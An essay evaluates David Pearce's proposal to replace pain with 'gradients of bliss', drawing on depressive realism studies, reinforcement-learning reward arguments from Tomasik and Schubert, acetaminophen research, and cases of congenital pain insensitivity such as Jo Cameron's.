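Pearce seems to accept that low mood has some intellectual value. BLTC's essay proposes keeping the "functional analogues of depressive realism" without the unpleasant feelings. Depressive realism is the idea that depressed people sometimes see their situation more accurately because they lack the optimistic bias of cheerful people.

The idea of depressive realism comes from experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in 1979. As *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* explains, students chose on each trial whether to press a button, and a light sometimes came on. In the crucial condition, the button had no effect. Students without depression overestimated their control over the light, and mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none.

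In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates, after preregistering their plan. They also tested participants for overconfidence. Depressive symptoms did not predict greater accuracy on either measure. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, participants with more symptoms overestimated their control in one of the two samples, while symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other.

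Alloy told Jordan News that this was not a direct replication. The new team repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. They measured depression before the day of the test and asked for judgements throughout the task instead of only at the end. They also found no illusion of control in people without depression, so there was no error for the depressed participants to avoid. These complaints are reasonable, but they make the effect look fragile. A 2012 analysis of 75 studies had already found a small overall effect, and *Moderately More Than You Wanted To Know Depressive Realism*, a review on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding that the effect weakened as experiments became more like ordinary life.

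Even the original result may not show that cheerful people reason badly. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work by Msetfi and colleagues, who found the effect only when the light came on often and the pauses between trials were long. The pauses matter because nobody could press the button during them and the light never came on. In an invented example, a student presses on 20 trials and sees the light on 15 of them, then holds back on 20 trials and again sees it on 15. The light comes on 75 per cent of the time either way, so the button does nothing. But if the student counts the pauses as 40 more occasions without a press or a light, the chance of a light without a press falls to 15 in 60, or 25 per cent, and pressing seems to raise it by 50 percentage points. A student who counted this way would be right to report some control.

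*Illusions of causality* offers another explanation for depressed people's accuracy: they are more passive. Someone who presses the button constantly sees many flashes just after a press, while someone who seldom presses it often sees the light come on by itself. If this explains their accuracy, a cheerful person could get the same benefit by sometimes not pressing, which is roughly how a scientist uses a control group.

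Other evidence suggests that depression also distorts judgement. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports a study in which people with depressive symptoms were unduly pessimistic about good things happening to them. They could become more hopeful when something good happened, but the change was easily reversed.

All this removes one reason to think that suffering makes people wise. It doesn't show that blissful people would be wise, since the comparison groups were ordinary people without much depression. There may also be a trade-off between thinking well and trying hard. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* argues that some irrational beliefs help people act. If part of a happy person's drive comes from overestimating the chance of success, correcting that mistake might weaken the drive.

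### Mania

Mania is the clearest case of high mood accompanied by bad judgement. Pearce describes it as uncontrolled excitement with grandiosity, racing ideas and a loss of critical insight, and says it is no recipe for scientific genius. He says it is so disastrous because of its effects on other people's lives. Many people with bipolar disorder, in which mania or hypomania usually alternates with depression, stop taking lithium partly because they remember how wonderful the high periods felt.

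The disorder affects around 1 per cent of people at some point in their lives, according to IEET's *Hypomania and the Hedonistic Imperative*. It shortens life expectancy by about 9.2 years, and as many as one in five people who have it die by suicide. These figures include harm from depressive periods, so they do not measure the harm from high mood alone.

Pearce wants people to be hyperthymic, which is different from being manic, but he also wants them to feel far better than hyperthymic people do now. Nobody knows whether manic people lose insight because their mood is so high or because of a separate fault that engineers could avoid. Pearce's claim that only differences in feeling matter, not the overall level, depends on the second explanation being correct.

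Pearce suggests using AI and formal decision theory to correct milder cases of rose-tinted thinking. That could help people who know their judgement might be off, but someone who has lost insight doesn't know it and may ignore the correction for the same reason that patients stop their lithium. A cautious programme would therefore raise mood in small steps and check judgement at each one, for example by scoring people's predictions against outcomes. It would also need people who had agreed beforehand to stop if the scores fell, and at least some of them should probably still be untreated.

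## Can a smaller pleasure do the work of pain?

Gradients of bliss will protect people only if a drop from one pleasure to a smaller one can motivate them to avoid harm as pain does now. This question is posed most exactly in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, expressed as a number. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, suggests training such programs with rewards (positive numbers) instead of punishments (negative numbers), and mentions Pearce's gradients as a parallel. But he doubts that changing the sign alone would make a program better off.

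### Adding a constant

Suppose a program acts for a fixed number of steps, *T*, and tries to collect the largest total reward. Adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the total for every course of action by *Tc*, so the best one is still the best. The same is true of an endless task in which later rewards count for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before, with γ between 0 and 1, the additions total *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + ... = *c*/(1 − γ). With *c* = 70 and γ = 0.9, every course of action gains 700, and the program behaves as before.

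Tomasik thinks it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could be just a minus sign. Computers store negative numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, without a minus sign.

The result fails when the program can affect how long the rewards last. Suppose a maze has a short route of 3 steps and a long one of 10, and each step earns −1. The short route totals −3 and the long one −10, so the program takes the short route. Add 2 to each step and the totals become +3 and +10. The program now takes the long route, and it will stay in the maze forever if nothing forces it to leave. The zero point matters here because the programmer added 2 to each step in the maze but nothing to the time after the exit.

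This exception helps Pearce a little, because animals can die, and a creature whose life averages +85 loses more by dying than one whose life averages 0. A happier person who understood this would have more reason to avoid fatal risks, which partly answers Gilbert's joke that animals without fear or pain are extinct. But rabbits presumably don't reason about death, and people would gain little extra reason to avoid injuries that are seldom fatal, such as a burnt finger.

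Another exception counts against Pearce and arises while the program is still learning. In a simple example, a program chooses between two levers that give rewards of 1 and 2. It starts with an estimate of 0 for each and always picks the lever with the higher estimate. If it tries the worse lever first, it gets 1, which is higher than its estimate of 0 for the other, so it never tries the better one. If both rewards are 3 lower, the worse lever gives −2. The program then switches to the better lever, which it still estimates at 0, gets −1, and stays with it.

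Raising the starting estimates by the same amount as the rewards fixes this. If people work at all like this, raising their mood without raising their expectations might leave them satisfied with the first tolerable option.

### Schubert's injured robot

Len Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, tried to imagine a robot that learns only from pleasure and has to look after an injured leg. If the robot enjoys nursing the leg, it will injure itself in order to nurse it. If it enjoys having escaped injury, it will go looking for danger. If it feels happier the safer it is, it may neglect an injury that happens by accident. Tomasik reproduces the argument on his website, Reducing Suffering.

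Pearce's remaining option is to move the whole scale upwards, so that a robot with an injured leg feels fairly good but still works hard to get help. Schubert replies that if the move changes no behaviour, the robot will still yell for help as though it were suffering, and "it seems that the pain would not have been banished after all". If the move does change behaviour, the robot may stop protecting its leg, in which case the smaller pleasure would not work as a warning.

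Pearce's position is easier to defend than this suggests, because pain causes a good deal of behaviour that protects nobody. Someone with a broken leg needs to keep their weight off it and see a doctor, but they don't need to scream, lie awake for a week or be unable to think about anything else. Tomasik makes a similar point about teachers, who can get a class through a maths test by being entertaining or by threatening to fail students. He also notes that people with very different hedonic set-points can usually hold down jobs.

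Tomasik is nevertheless a functionalist, which means he thinks a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes in turn. In his view, adding a constant without changing how a mind works would not change what it feels. He guesses that a working civilisation could never remove pain completely, because some systems would always have to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do. But he thinks it could reduce suffering dramatically by raising set-points and preventing conflict and injury.

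Functionalism threatens Pearce's proposal less than Schubert's argument suggests. Schubert considers only outward behaviour, whereas a functionalist also counts what goes on inside. Two people with broken legs may both limp and go to the hospital, but one can think only about the leg while the other enjoys talking to the driver. A functionalist can say that they feel different. Functionalism rules out only a change in hedonic levels that leaves everything else the same, and nobody could recalibrate a brain that way.

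Moving the scale would probably require a large physical change in the brain. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so Tomasik conjectures that animals use one system for reward and another for punishment. To keep someone permanently above zero, engineers would have to quieten the punishment system and make the reward system do more.

Tomasik concludes instead that if the two systems are separate only because of an accident of biology, the line between pleasure and pain looks somewhat arbitrary. He scores a severe headache, a mild headache, no headache and pleasant music at −6, −2, −1 and 0, then shows that adding 1048 to each score would make them all positive but describe the same preferences. He admits that people seem to experience severe pain as bad and intense pleasure as good, which a ranking alone cannot capture.

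An arbitrary zero would be awkward for Pearce, because a promise that nobody will ever fall below zero means little if zero can be set anywhere. A negative utilitarian also needs to know where suffering begins.

Pearce rejects functionalism. He holds that how an experience feels depends on the physical state of the brain, so two systems could behave alike but feel quite different. On this view, an injured person could limp, call for help and feel only slightly less wonderful than usual. But Pearce has to assume that a brain state of lesser pleasure could drive the behaviour that pain drives now. He also has to explain why harmful things hurt. If feelings had no effects, natural selection would not have favoured matching burns with agony and food with pleasure. So he must accept that the badness of pain affects behaviour, and then identify something else that could have the same effect.

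Functionalists assume that the causal roles in a mind together determine everything about its feelings. That is also hard to prove, and they still have to decide how finely to describe the roles.

Even for functionalists, the effect of adding a constant depends on which part of the system they identify with pleasure. *Qualia Optimization* (Thomas, 2025) explores what follows if artificial minds have feelings and similar mental states feel similar. One candidate for pleasure is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. Thomas suggests that if this error does in a program what dopamine does in a brain, a positive error might feel like whatever people feel when their dopamine rises.

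If so, adding 70 to each of a program's rewards would not make it lastingly happier. With γ = 0.9, once its expectations adjusted, the discounted value of the next situation would rise by 630 and the value of the present one by 700. Since 70 + 630 − 700 = 0, the error would be the same as before. The program would get a run of positive errors only until then, much as a lottery winner's extra happiness fades on the hedonic treadmill.

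Tomasik gives a reason to doubt that pleasure is a prediction error. When a monkey learns that a tone means juice is coming, its dopamine rises at the tone, but people know from experience that the pleasure comes from drinking. If pleasure comes from the reward itself, adding a constant might still do some good.

### Why animals have pain

On another page of Reducing Suffering, Tomasik doubts that gradients of bliss could work as well as Pearce hopes. He imagines a rabbit that feels +1 for a day of eating grass and −10,000 for being eaten by a fox. To keep the rabbit's feelings from going below zero, evolution would have had to give it 10,001 for the grass, 10,000 for an ordinary moment and 0 for the fox. It was easier for evolution to make one event terrible than to raise everything else so high. Tomasik also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues that feelings use energy, so brains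 do better to save them for unusual events.

This may explain why pain evolved, but it doesn't show that pain is necessary. People with plenty of food could probably sustain a brain that uses more energy.

A more practical difficulty is that neurons cannot fire below zero, so a system that signals bad news by firing less is limited by how fast it was firing beforehand. A separate pain system can start near zero and has much more room to rise. Dopamine neurons do fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, but Tomasik reports that the drop seems too small to register serious harm. This is part of the background to a 2002 model by Daw and colleagues, in which serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent. A brain that ran on gradients of bliss would therefore need either a high resting level with room for steep drops or a second warning system that could motivate people without feeling bad.

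Experiments on learning are more encouraging for Pearce. A review quoted on Reducing Suffering describes early studies in which rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. The first human studies also found that negative feedback worked better. Several researchers suspected that this was because negative feedback was more informative. With only two options, being told "wrong" identifies the right answer, whereas being told "right" might reflect a lucky guess. A study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

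Punishment may help animals learn partly because it provides information that a dip in pleasure could provide just as well. But these were tests of learning, and pain also has to make people stop what they are doing. Testing whether a rat learns which way to turn doesn't show whether a dip in pleasure would keep a person who wants to dance off a broken ankle for six weeks.

### Does pleasure need contrast?

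The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that the pleasures would survive in any case, and gives four objections to Pearce in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018). One is that people adapt to pleasures, but Pearce now intends to keep this hedonic treadmill. Another is that people who pursue happiness directly tend to fail to find it. That may be true, but someone whose parents chose the right genes would not have to pursue it. The other two are that pleasure needs contrast and that dulling pain dulls pleasure.

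Bastian's example of contrast is a hot spa, which feels better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath. He also describes a study in which Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers twelve film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. The volunteers' overall rating of a clip depended mainly on how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and little on its length.

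Both examples suggest that variation matters, and Pearce agrees, but neither shows that the low point has to be unpleasant. A peak only requires a lower point for comparison, and the scale Pearce envisions for the future has a wider range than ours. Bastian's argument also requires that a contrast between two pleasures be weaker than an equally large contrast between pain and pleasure, and the film clips do not test that.

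When the interviewer Nikola Danaylov asked how anyone could have pleasure without ever having pain, Pearce again pointed to lifelong depressives and to people who are almost always cheerful. If each feeling needed its opposite, lifelong depressives should hardly suffer. These examples refute the idea that pleasure and pain must balance out, but not the milder claim that a person must have felt some pain to feel pleasure, because even the most cheerful people have felt some pain.

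Tomasik adds a thought experiment. If happiness were only improvement on an unpleasant past, engineers could build a mind with false memories of a bad time and reset it every few seconds, so that it always felt improvement and never decline. So even if Bastian is right about contrast, a false memory of pain might be enough.

Bastian's other objection relies on research into the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). By his account, 167 students took either 1,000 mg of the drug or a placebo, waited an hour and rated forty pictures from −5 to +5. Durso, Luttrell and Way (2014) describe the two experiments in *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike*. For the first, they recruited 83 students and excluded six with abnormal ratings. Students on the placebo gave the most unpleasant pictures an average of −3.74 and the most pleasant ones +3.21. On acetaminophen the averages were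 −3.25 and +2.58, so the distance between the extremes shrank by about a sixth. Ratings of neutral pictures did not change. In the second experiment, the drug did not affect how much blue the students saw in the pictures, which suggests that it was not just making them careless.

Durso told the Association for Psychological Science that the drug could be seen as "an all-purpose emotion reliever". Later results are mixed. *A Social Analgesic?*, a 2019 study on which Way also worked, found that people who took acetaminophen felt less pleasure when they read about other people's good experiences, although they judged those experiences to be about as pleasant as the placebo group did. In *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021) gave students the same dose and found, in the 143 people for whom they had data, that it did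 not alter the brain's usual responses to emotional pictures. They measured brain waves instead of ratings, so this does not refute the original finding, but it is a reason to be less confident in it.

If the finding is correct, acetaminophen squeezes the scale towards the middle, whereas Pearce wants to raise and stretch it. One drug that dulls both ends of the scale does not show that every treatment must. Bastian would need to explain why at least one person who feels very little pain is nevertheless happy.

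### Bodies without a warning

People born with congenital insensitivity to pain show how much damage the absence of pain can do. In 2006 the geneticist James Cox and colleagues described six children from families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All of them had injured their lips or tongues by biting them as small children, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections that adults noticed only when the child limped or stopped using a limb. The first case the researchers heard of was a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

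The children had mutations in SCN9A, one of the genes that Pearce hopes to adjust. The gene also affects smell. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* describes a family of Turkish descent in which the examined members who felt no pain also could not smell anything.

This is strong evidence against switching pain off without replacing it, but Pearce proposes keeping a signal and changing how it feels. These children had no signal, so we cannot tell from their injuries whether a pleasant one would have protected them.

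The surgeon Paul Brand came closer to testing that. He treated people with leprosy, which can destroy the nerves that sense pain, and he saw patients ruin their hands and feet through ordinary use. As he recalls in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, his team tried to build a warning system that would not hurt. They fitted gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the patient pressed too hard. Patients understood the signal and often ignored it. The team then switched to an electric shock, delivered where the patient could still feel it. Patients responded to the shock, but one who wanted to finish a job would turn the device off first and turn it on again afterward. Brand eventually abandoned the project, convinced that a warning had to be unpleasant and out of the patient's control.

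Brand's result is the most troubling evidence for Pearce, because it shows that people can get all the information they need about damage from a signal and still not put down a hammer. But Brand's lights and sounds took nothing away from his patients, whereas a dip in pleasure would. A fairer test of Pearce's idea would have played music that the patients loved and faded it whenever they pressed too hard.

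The off switch is a separate problem that ordinary pain also has, since people take painkillers to keep working. Signals built into the nervous system would be harder to turn off than a glove. But someone absorbed in a task at +95 might still put up with a sore foot at +73 long enough to harm the foot.

Speed may be less of an obstacle. A spinal reflex starts to pull a hand off a hot stove before the person feels any pain, so engineers could in principle keep the reflex and change only the feeling that follows. That feeling has to make people rest the hand afterwards and be more careful around the stove. These effects are slower than the reflex and closer to those of hunger and weariness in Hume's examples.

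Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations*, report that doctors in Inverness noticed Jo Cameron's insensitivity to pain when she was 66 and needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. She scored 0 on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

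Cameron is therefore a counterexample to the idea that losing pain means losing happiness. She also reached her sixties and raised two children, so a life with very little pain and fear need not be short. But she has had to rely on her sense of smell and on a health service run by people who feel pain. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh, and doctors found many scars on her arms and hands. Her hip had badly degenerated without hurting, so she had no warning to rest it or see a doctor sooner.

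She also reported memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence. Habib and colleagues point out that blocking the FAAH enzyme impairs short-term memory in animals. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes it less active, and a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide, a chemical the enzyme breaks down, than the blood of people in the comparison group.

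Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, copied the deletion into human cells and found that FAAH's output fell by about half. The missing DNA includes a sequence that boosts FAAH, and without FAAH-OUT the cell also tends to silence FAAH chemically. Many other genes behaved differently in cells from Cameron's skin. Nobody yet knows which of these changes makes her cheerful and which lets her burn her hands, or whether anyone could have the cheerfulness without the burns. Drugs can also block FAAH, but none has reached patients outside trials.

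Cameron's case still doesn't test gradients of bliss, because her mutations weaken the warning rather than turn it into a smaller pleasure. She told the researchers that when she ate Scotch bonnet chillies, which are among the hottest, she felt no discomfort, only a brief "pleasant glow". Pearce's proposal needs the opposite change. To protect her from a hot stove, the heat would have to feel less pleasant than whatever she was feeling before she touched it.
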